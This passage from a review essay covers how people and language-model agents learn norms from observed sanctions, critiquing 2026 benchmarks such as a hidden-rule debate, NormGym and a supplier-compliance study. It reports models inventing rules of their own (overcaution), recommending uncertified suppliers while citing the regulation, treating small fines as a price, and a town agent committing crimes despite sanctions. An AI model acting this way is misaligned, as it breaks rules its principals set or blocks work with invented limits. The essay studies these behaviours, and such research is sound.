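### What onlookers conclude about the act and the punisher

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied onlookers directly. Adults in the United States read stories about invented societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and decides whether to take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Nobody knows what daxing is, so the researchers could control what participants believed about it. Before and after learning of the decision, participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the act was and how much justice, bias and selfishness motivated the punisher.

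In the first study, with 358 participants, punishment usually made an act seem worse, but the size of the effect depended on what participants already believed. If they knew nothing about the act and had read that the punisher cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong when it was punished than when it was not. The difference was about 0.7 points if the punisher did not particularly care about justice, and only about 0.3 points if participants had read that the act was harmless. Punishing a harmless act mostly changed their view of the punisher, who seemed about 1.5 points less concerned with justice than someone who did nothing. If participants already considered the act wrong, the punisher seemed about 2.2 points more concerned with justice than someone who did nothing.

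Radkani and colleagues explain these judgments by "inverse planning", in which an onlooker works backward from a choice to the reasons for it. Leaving out some scaling constants, the onlooker assumes that a punisher values a possible response as

U = b × (effect on the target) + j × (fit between response and offense) + s × (effect on the punisher)

Here b is the punisher's bias for or against the target, j is concern for justice and s is selfishness. The onlooker also assumes that the probability of each response is proportional to e^(βU), so responses the punisher values more are more likely, and β measures how consistently the punisher chooses the best one. After seeing the response, the onlooker uses Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about b, j, s and the wrongness of the act all at once.

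A simpler example shows why these beliefs have to move together. Suppose a fair punisher punishes 90 percent of wrong acts and 10 percent of harmless ones, while a spiteful punisher punishes 80 percent of both. Three onlookers are each 80 percent sure that the punisher is fair, but they disagree about the act:

| Belief that the act is wrong, before the punishment | Belief that the act is wrong, afterward | Belief that the punisher is fair, afterward |
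|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 80% |
| 50% | 79% | 71% |
| 10% | 29% | 47% |

The onlookers still disagree on some things after seeing more punishments. After four punishments, the onlooker in the top row is 85 percent sure that the punisher is fair, while the one in the bottom row is only 39 percent sure.

In the fourth study, some participants read that daxing was harmful and others read that it was harmless. Both groups then saw the punisher act harshly on four consecutive days. Their judgments again diverged, ending up 2.0 points apart on how wrong daxing was and 1.7 points apart on how much the punisher cared about justice, although neither group had read anything about the punisher's motives. A third group, which knew nothing about daxing but trusted the punisher, came to agree with the participants who thought it was harmful.

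These results suggest an improvement to the CNM, whose classifier ignores who fired the zap. In another of the studies, with 535 participants, people learned more about an act's wrongness when an ally of the target punished it than when a competitor did. A CNM agent might give less weight to a zap from an agent that was competing for the same berry. The public record already identifies both agents, so the designers would not need to collect new data. However, Radkani and colleagues measured what people believed about punishers in authority, not how people then behaved or what they learned from their peers.

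### Learning how a group punishes

Onlookers can also learn how people in a group usually punish. In a study by Désilets and colleagues, participants who had mostly seen one type of punishment became more likely to choose it for other violations, but the effect was small. Only three of the 22 reactions they saw were to do nothing. Even so, the estimated chance that a typical participant would choose the punishment they had mostly seen rose only from 2.6 to 6.0 percent for gossip, from 1.2 to 2.7 percent for avoiding the offender, and from 1.0 to 1.6 percent for confrontation. The study had no group that saw mostly inaction, so it cannot show how much participants' reactions would have changed anyway.

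Overall, participants did not come to see the violations as more inappropriate. This is at most weak evidence against the message view, because the violations were familiar and participants had little to learn about whether people disapproved of them. Inappropriateness ratings did rise by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale for violations where a participant switched from doing nothing to punishing. But this analysis selects cases where someone had become harsher for any reason, so it does not show that watching others caused the change.

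### Whether people need a built-in motive to punish

If people start punishing because they have seen others do it, they may not need a special motive to punish. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialized for norms, including a motive to punish violators. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead that young children obey and enforce norms through general learning processes that many animals share.

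In Heyes's account, a child who hands over a toy and gets a hug becomes more likely to give again. A child who only watches this happen can learn the same thing, because she has come to associate seeing hugs with pleasant experiences of her own. Rats and birds also learn this way, so a child can learn from rewards and punishments given to others without grasping them as messages about a rule. After enough repetition, the act can become enjoyable in itself. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who had learned to stand whenever an adult entered the room. Children learn later to think in terms of what people ought to do, largely from what adults and other children say about behavior.

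Heyes accepts that people sometimes punish for the sake of punishing, but doubts that this requires a mechanism specific to norms or to humans. Laboratory rodents will work for a chance to fight. People in experiments often pay to punish strangers, but in field studies and small-scale societies they seldom do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Heyes suspects that some participants in experiments punish to please the researchers.

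Her critics question whether obeying and enforcing in this sense have anything to do with norms. Monsó and Moore (2023) argue in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* that if these behaviors are enough, many simple animals may have norms, perhaps even fruit flies, which copy one another's choice of mates and so develop local traditions. If talk about norms is also necessary, the definition excludes animals without language from the start. Monsó and Moore also ask where such talk comes from, since a child must somehow get from "I do not like your behavior," which reports one person's feelings, to "Your behavior is inappropriate," which appeals to a standard that others are supposed to share.

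Two other critics, Westra and Evans, ask "what is compliance, if not compliance with a rule?" Heyes (2023) replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that this is a great question, and agrees that the behaviors involved vary enormously. This variety makes the objection harder to answer, because enforcement can be a frown, a fine or a silence, and it is hard to see what these have in common without mentioning a rule.

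Heyes's account suggests that designers could give an agent a dislike of unfamiliar behavior instead of a built-in motive like the CNM's pseudoreward. In a group where most members obey the rules, this agent would be unfriendly to rule-breakers. But it would be just as unfriendly to harmless eccentrics and, in a group of free riders, to anyone who started to work. Children show a milder form of this fault. Heyes describes evidence that they disapprove of someone whose taste in music is unusual for the group.

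Monsó and Moore distinguish a personal dislike from a shared standard, which is a reason to prefer the CNM here, because its classifier predicts the group's disapproval rather than the agent's own discomfort. Designers also don't have to make agents learn to punish the way children do, whichever account of children is right. The evidence that people seldom punish when doing so leaves them worse off is more relevant to how strong a built-in motive to punish should be, since an agent with a strong one might punish far more often than the people around it would.

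### A sanction as something to remember

Leibo and colleagues go further than Heyes by explaining behavior without any reward signal. They first set out their theory in 2024, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. It models a person as an actor with a memory and a network like a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to continue text it is given. To decide what to do, the person in effect asks what someone like them would do in a situation like this, and the network completes the answer.

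For example, suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the network continues with "Alice eats the apple". If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the network will probably continue with "Alice eats the banana". Alice never has to compare numerical values for the two fruits.

A sanction is one more thing to remember. In the theory, an actor has "contextual sanction sensitivity" to a reaction s in a context c if remembering that someone reacted with s to an act makes the actor less likely to perform that act in that context. In slightly simplified symbols,

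p(a | o, m′, c) < p(a | o, m, c)

where a is the act, o is what the actor now observes and m is the actor's memory. The altered memory, m′, is the same except that at least one record of somebody doing a now also includes another person's reaction, s. The remembered act need not be identical to a, as long as the network treats the two as having nearly the same meaning.

Suppose there is a bowl of apples in the kitchen at Alice's office. With invented probabilities, her memories might affect her as follows:

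| What Alice remembers | Chance that she takes an apple |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone taking one | 0.70 |
| Bob took one | 0.80 |
| Bob took one, and Carol called it disgraceful | 0.30 |

Alice is sensitive to Carol's remark in this context, because 0.30 is less than 0.80. Nobody has ever scolded Alice, and Bob may not have heard what Carol said. If the memory does not make her less likely to eat apples at home, Alice is sensitive to the remark at the office but not at home.

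Bob's example alone raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.80 because people in the theory also follow precedent. Precedent can also explain why people enforce norms. If Alice remembers several colleagues scolding people who took apples, she becomes more likely to scold the next person who takes one, even without a reward. With enough repetition, the network itself changes, and she leaves the apples alone without needing to remember Carol.

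The 2026 version of the definition adds a memory of both the act and the reaction, so it compares the bottom row with the top one. The two versions can give different results for a mild rebuke. If Carol's remark lowered the probability only from 0.80 to 0.75, it would meet the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one, because Bob's example would have outweighed the rebuke and left the probability above 0.70.

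Neither inequality distinguishes disapproval from other discouraging news. If Carol had told Bob that the apples were sour, Alice would also be less likely to take one. Leibo and colleagues therefore define sanctions separately, as acts or remarks that convey approval or disapproval, and add that people have to learn which ones do. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions, but, like Vinitsky and colleagues, they assume that newcomers can recognize those sanctions.

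### Whether a theory of norms can do without reward

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion can explain this too. If someone aims to maximize profit, a good enough network will continue with profitable actions. In the 2024 version, they concede that reward-based theories can also fit all the facts, but argue that their own is simpler. A modeler who uses rewards has to choose numbers beforehand, such as the penalty for being shot in the poisoned-berry experiment, and small changes in these numbers can alter the result. Reward-based theories also tend to take tastes as given, although people acquire many of their tastes from those around them. Leibo and colleagues also say that standard reinforcement learning does not easily explain how people learn norms by observing others.

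The CNM, which Leibo coauthored, partly answers this last objection. It is a reinforcement learner that learns from sanctions on others, and the 2024 version of the theory describes its classifier as compatible with pattern completion. Its agents don't learn to obey by watching others being sanctioned, but they could if their designers added an internal penalty for breaking norms, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did. The designers would still have to choose the size of the penalty, which is the kind of choice that Leibo and colleagues want to avoid.

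It is also hard to say which theory is simpler. Pattern completion needs no reward function, but its network has learned from an enormous record of people obeying, breaking and discussing norms. Leibo and colleagues respond that theories based on reward need a similar network to represent common sense. That may be true of theories about adults, but the berry agents learned to punish and obey starting from random weights, so researchers could use them to study how such behavior begins. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about the origins of culture.

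Some evidence from neuroscience supports a role for reward. According to Heyes, learning that others agree with one's judgment activates the brain's reward system, and learning what a group prefers relies on the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms as learning which box earns points. Leibo and colleagues admit that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine. Language models are also not a clear example of behavior without reward, because developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning before release.

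A theory that can reproduce the behavior of any reward maximizer makes few predictions until someone specifies the network. A language model is an already specified network, so researchers can add a sanction to its context and measure whether the sanctioned act becomes less likely.

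## Testing whether language models can learn arbitrary norms, 2026

Language models are trained on text about many norms, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a particular norm from sanctions. If a model sees someone scold a litterer and then uses a trash can, it may only have recalled that littering is wrong. Silly rules avoid this problem. A model could not have learned from its training data that a particular group ignores anyone whose messages lack a dagger symbol (†), so a newcomer that starts adding daggers must have learned to do so from the group.

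In October 2026, Wynn, Satija and colleagues released *Reading the Room*, which tested language models on 48 such rules. They adapted 38 from a public test of how well models follow instructions. For example, a message might have to include a check mark, use the word "true" exactly twice, or stay under 30 words. The other ten involve invented words, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

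A model may well have seen instructions like these before, but it starts with no information about which one a group enforces. Following a rule is weaker evidence of learning when the rule matches what models tend to do anyway. In one of the paper's tables, the rule that newcomers followed most often was to write at least three paragraphs, which a model might do without having learned the rule.

### A debate with a hidden rule

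The group has two insiders, which run on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and a newcomer, which runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They debate difficult multiple-choice questions from a collection called MMLU-Pro. The insiders know the rule and always follow it. Suppose it requires a dagger in every message:

1. All three write a first answer. The newcomer's contains no dagger, so each insider sends it the words "No response." and keeps its reasoning to itself.
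2. The newcomer drafts another answer without their help. If it has a normative module, which may run on a more capable model, the module edits the draft to fit its current guess about the rule.
3. The edited answer contains a dagger, so the insiders share their latest answers and reasoning.
4. The newcomer revises its answer in light of theirs. After three rounds, the researchers score its final answer.

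Each run covers 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly just watches the insiders talk, so it starts out with plenty of correct examples. By the last question it always takes part.

Refusing to engage is the only sanction. Silence counts as approval in the CNM, but here it is the punishment, and the newcomer gets no hint about what it did wrong. The sanction is perfectly reliable, though, because the insiders refuse every message that breaks the rule and no others.

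### Memory without a module

As a baseline, the researchers gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies, but no module. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent, well below its accuracy when the insiders shared their reasoning unconditionally. The baseline newcomer seldom followed the rules even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model from Anthropic.

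Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a component dedicated to norms. But the baseline also had no instructions about norms. It was told only to find constructive ways to revive the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, whereas every module comes with an instruction either to match the insiders' messages or to look for a hidden rule. An obvious check would be to keep the memory, leave out the module and add one sentence saying that the group may have an unstated rule. The 2024 experiments with normative modules left a similar question open.

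### Which modules use the sanctions

The researchers tried four modules, which differ in what they know about the insiders' refusals:

| Module | What it does | What it learns of the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to match sample conversations among insiders | Nothing |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit | Only a general remark that insiders are unhelpful to those who break the rule |
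| Contrastive | Looks for the simplest rule that separates the insiders' messages from the newcomer's rejected ones, then edits | Which messages the insiders rejected |
| Theory of Mind | Compares the messages, estimates what each insider believes the rule to be, revises its own guess, then edits | Indirect signs |

"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe. Only the Contrastive module uses the refusals directly, although Wynn and colleagues describe both it and the Theory of Mind module as focusing mainly on sanctions. The first step of the Theory of Mind module receives the newcomer's messages without the replies to them. A later step estimates how strongly each insider is enforcing the rule, but it does so from a summary of the first step.

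The newcomer followed the rule most often with Direct Edit, 61 percent of the time, even though that module's input includes no sanctions and its prompt never mentions a norm. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 percent with GPT-5 nano and 6 percent with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every edit based on it. If every pairing of module and model counts equally, the other two modules must have averaged about 48 percent.

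The prompts handicap the modules that use sanctions, so this ranking doesn't show that sanctions are useless to a newcomer. The Contrastive module's editing prompt forbids special characters, yet 16 of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind module's prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in length, which is bad advice if the rule is to write fewer than 30 words. Both modules' prompts also suggest looking for required words, symbols and formatting, which are hints a real newcomer would not have.

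Making the Theory of Mind module more elaborate had little measured effect. In a smaller experiment with six rules, the basic version followed the rule 20 percent of the time. Adding estimates of what the insiders think of the newcomer, or asking the module how confident it was, changed this by about one percentage point. That is well within the noise, since each rule was run only once and the standard error was about 15 points.

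### Finding a rule and carrying it out

Rules that need only one small change were the easiest:

| What the rule requires | How often the newcomer followed it |
|---|---|
| A symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| An invented word somewhere, or at the start or end | About 45% |
| A word at least a set number of times | 42% |
| Control of the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| An invented word in place of an ordinary one | 30% |
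| A word exactly a set number of times | 17% |

A newcomer may fail to discover a rule, or discover it and fail to carry it out. Anyone who has to avoid the word "and" for a whole message will slip now and then, however well they know the rule. Running the test with the rule stated in the newcomer's prompt would separate these failures. Without that comparison, the low scores at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about learning.

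Compliance also varied between rules that were equally easy to carry out. With Direct Edit running on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2 percent of the time when that was the required word. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how models split words into pieces and which examples a newcomer happens to see may both matter. If a module tends to learn a rule either early or not at all, luck in the first few debates could decide the outcome of a whole run.

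The individual figures may also be unreliable. The paper's discussion gives a rate of 79 percent for the check-mark rule, while a table in its appendix gives 55 percent. The same table includes 23 rules outside the 48, and newcomers followed 19 of these at most 3 percent of the time. One of the 19, which requires an arrow pointing left, has a rate of zero, while the rule requiring an arrow pointing right has a rate of 40 percent. These two rules should be equally hard, so the researchers probably ran the extra rules under different conditions.

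How often the rules were followed depended heavily on the model running the module. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5 nano. Wynn and colleagues write that the lack of normative competence is not merely a matter of insufficient prompting or scale. Their results fit that claim poorly, since the largest of these three models followed the rules about twice as often as the others, and several of the prompts could be better.

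### Copying habits along with the rule

A newcomer that follows a rule may only be copying whatever the insiders do. To test this, the researchers gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the insiders also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A newcomer that understood the rule would adopt only the lightning bolt.

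Most newcomers copied the habits too. The better a combination of module and model followed the rule, the more it tended to over-imitate in this way. In this run, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but it also described the star and both words as required. In another run, the Contrastive module missed the required star and settled on "velmish". More accurate descriptions of the rule were not associated with less copying. However, the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules over-imitated somewhat less than the others, which is a point in favor of using sanctions.

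Many combinations copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. This comparison overstates the problem, because the researchers counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any of the habits. If the insiders have three habits and a newcomer copies each behavior it sees independently with 40 percent probability, it follows the rule in 40 percent of its messages but copies at least one habit in 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, of them.

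Copying everything is also a sensible policy at first, because an extra star does no harm, while leaving out the lightning bolt means losing the insiders' help. But a newcomer whose messages always include everything never finds out which part matters. To learn that, it has to leave something out on purpose. With four candidates, it could send a message containing just two of them and see whether the insiders reply. That would narrow the rule down to two candidates, and a second message would settle it. Two experiments would take up little of a 50-question run, but the modules always edit a message to fit their best guess and cannot plan experiments. Wynn and colleagues leave such strategies to future work.

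### When copying uses up the word limit

To make copying a burden, the researchers then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the insiders long-winded habits. These included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet and writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet before answering. A sonnet takes roughly 110 words, so a newcomer that opens with one has fewer than half its words left for the question.

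Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination, whereas a selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both fell by more than half under every module. The losses were largest for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier test, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying indiscriminately until they ran out of room.

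Copying may well be the main cause, but the experiment changed two things at once:

| Insiders' habits | Without the new limit | With the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short, such as a star | Tested | Not tested |
| Long, such as a sonnet | Not tested | Tested |

The limit alone could explain part of the fall, because a module that trims a message to 200 words may cut the required symbol or the reasoning. This effect is probably small, since the newcomer's ordinary instructions already asked for fewer than 200 words. The long habits could also contribute without any limit, because a dagger is much harder to notice beside a sonnet than in a short answer. Filling the two empty cells in the table would show how much each change contributed.

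The two losses are also not independent, because a newcomer that breaks the rule gets no help from the insiders and so becomes less accurate. The fall in accuracy therefore adds little to the evidence that the newcomer failed to follow the rule.

### Whether children copy more selectively

Wynn and colleagues contrast these models with children, who also over-imitate. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an earlier comparison in which chimpanzees that could see how an object worked skipped the unnecessary steps in a demonstration, while three- and four-year-old children copied them all.

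Children may copy unnecessary steps because they think the steps are part of how one ought to do things. Ben Kenward and colleagues argued in 2010 that norm learning explains over-imitation better than mistaken ideas about cause and effect. The results of Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also favor norm learning over causal confusion or a wish to bond with the demonstrator. In the experiments that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) review, a child watches someone get a reward by performing one useful action and one useless one. Most children then perform both. When a puppet takes its turn and leaves out the useless action, children often tell it, unprompted, that it has made a mistake. In the study of school-age children, those who copied an unnecessary action rated it as more irrational, so they can hardly have thought it was needed to get the result.

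If children copy because they suspect a norm, they should copy less when they have less reason to suspect one. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action, and found that children aged four to six tended to copy the majority unless the majority's action was useless. Keupp and others (2016), cited by Wynn and colleagues, found that preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a material cost.

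People are not always so careful, though. *Social Learning in the Real-World* observed children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. Both groups over-imitated heavily, which the study describes as consistent with indiscriminate copying. Nobody has run the debate test on people. A person who joined two strangers and saw one use a star in every message might well add a star too, at least until they had a reason to save words.

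### Punishments that everyone can see

NormGym, a test by Li and colleagues, also came out of Gillian Hadfield's collaborations and appeared a month after the debate study. In a simulated café, a newcomer has to reach a counter or a chair and then leave. The café has one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or forming a queue that bends one step to the left. Six to ten agents share the space, and at least one of them ignores the norm, so the newcomer can watch others get punished and doesn't have to rely on silence alone.

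After 200 steps, the newcomer has to act on what it has learned, first in the café and then in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. It succeeds only if it finishes its task without a single violation:

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 91% | 89% |
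| Best human performance on each norm | 88% | 88% |

The fourth row provides a comparison that the debate test lacks. It shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can follow these norms when it knows them, so most of its failures come from not learning them.

In the last row, Li and colleagues report only the best result among the people who tried each norm, not the performance of a typical person. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If every person had a 41 percent chance of success on every norm, the best of four would succeed 1 − 0.59⁴, or 88 percent, of the time. The figures are therefore compatible with an average person doing worse than Claude Opus 5. The researchers say they included people to check that the norms were learnable, not to estimate average ability.

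The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved mainly in the first 50 steps and then leveled off, even though the models kept breaking it. They learned more from their own violations than from other agents'. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to stay more than six squares away from agents in other groups. Other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model dropped it only after it received a penalty.

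Part of this difference may come from how the researchers built the agents. By their description, the text record of recent steps notes when the newcomer itself was sanctioned. Sanctions on others appear as marks in the current image, so a model may have a poorer record of them. Recording both kinds of sanction in the same way would test this.

The two studies differ in how directly compliance reveals the rule, which may explain why newcomers in the debate copied the insiders too readily while those in the café learned almost nothing from others' compliance. In the debate, a message with a dagger in it displays the rule, and the modules' prompts point the model toward such patterns. In the café, someone who leaves by the left door shows only that this door is allowed. To learn that the other doors are forbidden, an observer has to notice that nobody uses them even when they are closer.

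Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would mistake a habit for the norm. They took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated, unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of them and never named the habit as the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right-of-way. Overall, the model did much better than the newcomers in the debate, but it had already mastered these norms, so the result shows what it can do on easy cases.

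On harder norms, models still added rules of their own. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent had no basis in the norm or the instructions. For example, it correctly described how to queue but also invented areas to avoid. Such unnecessary caution may not lead to a violation, but it can make an agent slow or unhelpful.

Neither study includes the newest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by the end of 2026. The debate study's results for modules come from much weaker models than those in NormGym, and the study uses a small newcomer, one kind of task and one kind of sanction. Its evidence supports the conclusion that these particular designs don't separate norms from habits, but not the stronger conclusion that current language models lack normative competence. NormGym suggests that the best models have a good deal of this competence but use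 it unreliably.

### Skills that the tests leave out

Normative competence involves more than finding one rule. In their research agenda, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer with little supervision. They list several abilities it would need:

| Ability | What the purchasing agent might have to do |
|---|---|
| Notice sanctions and trace them to their causes | Work out why several suppliers have stopped replying |
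| Predict reactions to new acts | Foresee how customers would take a price increase during a shortage |
| Learn what sanctioning has in common across groups | Recognize disapproval in an unfamiliar market |
| Find and consult authorities | Check whether a court has ruled against a supplier |
| Stay aligned with its owner | Tell the retailer what breaking a norm is likely to cost |

The debate and the café mostly test the first ability. *SCENE* (2026) concerns a closely related ability, recognizing norms and sanctions in group chats. A newcomer in the debate cannot consult an authority or explain its choices to an owner.

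Li and colleagues made a start on the third ability by training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and testing it on others of the same type. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm raised its accuracy from 53 to 80 percent, but it still never completed a café task without a violation. Training it both to judge moves and to choose permitted ones raised its success rate from zero to 14 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from what happened to others. The result may not carry over to larger models.

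Hadfield and colleagues expect agents to do better in human societies because norms there share a structure, which includes having many rules and having institutions that are easy to consult. The two tests deliberately remove most of this structure by giving each group one arbitrary rule and no authority to ask, so they may underestimate how well a model would manage in a real workplace. In other ways the tests are easier than a workplace, because the punishments are consistent and the rules never change.

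The agenda also calls for agents that enforce norms, such as by refusing to deal with companies that break the law. If agents replaced human buyers but did business with anyone, companies would have less reason to obey the law. Neither the debate nor the café tests enforcement, because newcomers have no way to sanction anyone. Children, by contrast, correct the puppet almost as soon as they have learned the routine. The debate could test for this by adding a second newcomer after the first has learned to use daggers, then checking whether the first answers a message without one.

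## Whether sanctions change what language-model agents do, 2026

An agent can identify a rule and still break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which a language model, acting as a company's purchasing assistant, recommended a supplier that lacked a certificate required by regulation. The model's explanation mentioned the rule in 96 percent of these cases. The debate and café tests measured how well newcomers infer a norm, but an agent must also act on the norm it infers.

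Two other studies placed agents in groups where sanctions took place. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had agents compete for customers or fish and report one another's violations. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town whose residents could rob and punch one another. The three studies differ in what the sanction is, who learns of it and what the researchers measured:

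| Study | Sanction | Who learns of it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues | A fine on the company | The agent, from its prompt | Whether the agent picks a certified supplier |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Permanent removal | The other agents, from a list of banned agents | Which agents the group loses |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | A loss of influence | The offender, while every prompt describes the policy | How many crimes agents commit |

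### Punishment in training and punishment in a prompt

The berry agents and the CNM agents learned from punishment through changes to their networks' weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. A small example shows how this works. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden apple with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is a single weight. Each time it takes one, a standard training method changes h by

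ηr(1 − p)

where r is the reward and η sets the size of the step. If h starts at 0, η is 0.1 and each apple brings a penalty of 10, three punishments lower p from 50 percent to 38, then 25, then 13 percent. The agent doesn't have to remember the punishments or understand the rule. But an onlooker's reward is 0, so its weight stays the same.

The language-model agents in these three studies have fixed weights, so a sanction affects them only through their context, the text that the model reads before it responds. One sentence may be enough, and it can describe somebody else's punishment, so onlookers can learn as easily as the offender. But the effect lasts only while the text stays in the context. Ye and Steinhardt's agents see their own observations and actions from the latest five rounds and lose the details of anything earlier.

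Researchers disagree about how well models learn from rewards in context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that models can improve at a task by reading their earlier attempts and the reward for each. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found a similar improvement on programming and simulated science tasks, but most of it remained when they reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best. They also measured how often a model repeated its worst earlier attempt at a programming problem:

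| What the model reads | How often it repeats its worst attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% |
| Ten earlier attempts, without scores | 3.1% |
| Ten earlier attempts, with true scores | 2.5% |
| Ten earlier attempts, all marked as failures | 2.3% |
| A written summary of what went wrong | 0.5% |

Low scores discouraged repetition slightly, but showing the attempt encouraged it much more. If the same holds for sanctions, a bare log of offenses and penalties could make the offenses more likely. Whether it does is very uncertain, because Kwon and colleagues tested neither sanctions nor the largest models. The last row also suggests that the form of the record matters. A sentence saying that someone was fined, and why, is more like the written summary than a score beside a transcript.

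### What a sentence about a fine can do

Okamoto and colleagues gave twelve models the role of Penny, an assistant who helps colleagues choose suppliers and is told to keep costs down. The cheapest printer toner costs $2,800, but its supplier has no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200. Penny's prompt mentions a state regulation on uncertified purchases, and some versions also give a fine and the rough likelihood of an audit.

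A small fine often led to lower compliance than no fine. When told only that the regulation existed, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 60 percent of trials with no fine, 8 percent with a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit, and 100 percent with a fine of $7,200 and a "likely" audit. Even when told that the state required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34 percent of trials with the small fine, compared with 100 percent without it.

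Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's finding that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centers introduced a fine. Parents may have begun to treat the fine as a price for being late rather than a penalty for breaking a rule. For Penny, breaking the rule is cheaper on average, since a 20 percent chance of paying $2,400 costs $480, while a certified supplier costs $2,400 extra. But the same prompt reveals that the state seldom checks, which may suggest that nobody takes the rule seriously. Stating the fine without the chance of an audit would help separate these explanations.

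The researchers then kept the small fine and added a few sentences to the prompt. Grok's compliance varied enormously:

| What the prompt adds | Grok's compliance |
|---|---|
| Another office bought uncertified toner and escaped an audit | 4% |
| Nothing | 8% |
| A local paper named companies that use uncertified suppliers | 32% |
| Competitors have started to require certificates | 36% |
| Another office bought certified toner and passed an audit | 60% |
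| Community groups are criticizing companies that use uncertified suppliers | 68% |
| An audit led to a fine for another office | 92% |

The rise from 8 to 68 percent doesn't show that Grok respects a community's norm more than a government's, because the prompt appears to have contained both. One of the paper's captions says the community's criticism replaced the regulation, while the appendix says it was added to the regulation. The results fit the appendix better. The sentences about the community mention no fine, yet Grok complied 100 percent of the time without a fine and 68 percent with the small one, so the regulation, which carries the fine, must still have been in the prompt. Grok therefore had two reasons to comply instead of one, and the experiment doesn't show which source it would follow if they conflicted.

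With only 25 trials, a result of 68 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 48 to 83 percent, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance. The pattern also holds across the models. With no fine, they complied an average of 69 percent of the time when given only the regulation and 94 percent when also given the community's criticism.

The message about a fined office is the study's closest example of a sanction that an onlooker learns about. It raised Grok's compliance by 84 points and Gemini's by 68, but GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, hardly changed. The message also included the amount of the fine, $4,800, which was twice the amount in the regulation, and a note that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind. A message about an office that complied and passed its audit, with no punishment, also raised Grok's compliance by 52 points. So a good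 part of the effect may come from learning that audits happen, or that other offices take the rule seriously.

Penny also makes only one decision in these tests, right after reading the news. Other sentences can lower compliance as much as the news raises it. When a colleague added that the certified suppliers would deliver too late, every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or less at the small fine.

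### An agent that 54 sanctions did not stop

Hyland-Wood and colleagues followed ten agents, all running Grok 4.20, over many decisions in a simulated town. The agents took a turn every game hour and could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In the third of the paper's four studies, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. In five runs, a report led to a sanction with a probability taken from Australian police statistics. In five others, a signed record of every action proved every true report. The researchers helped design the recording system, and they published their hypotheses before each study.

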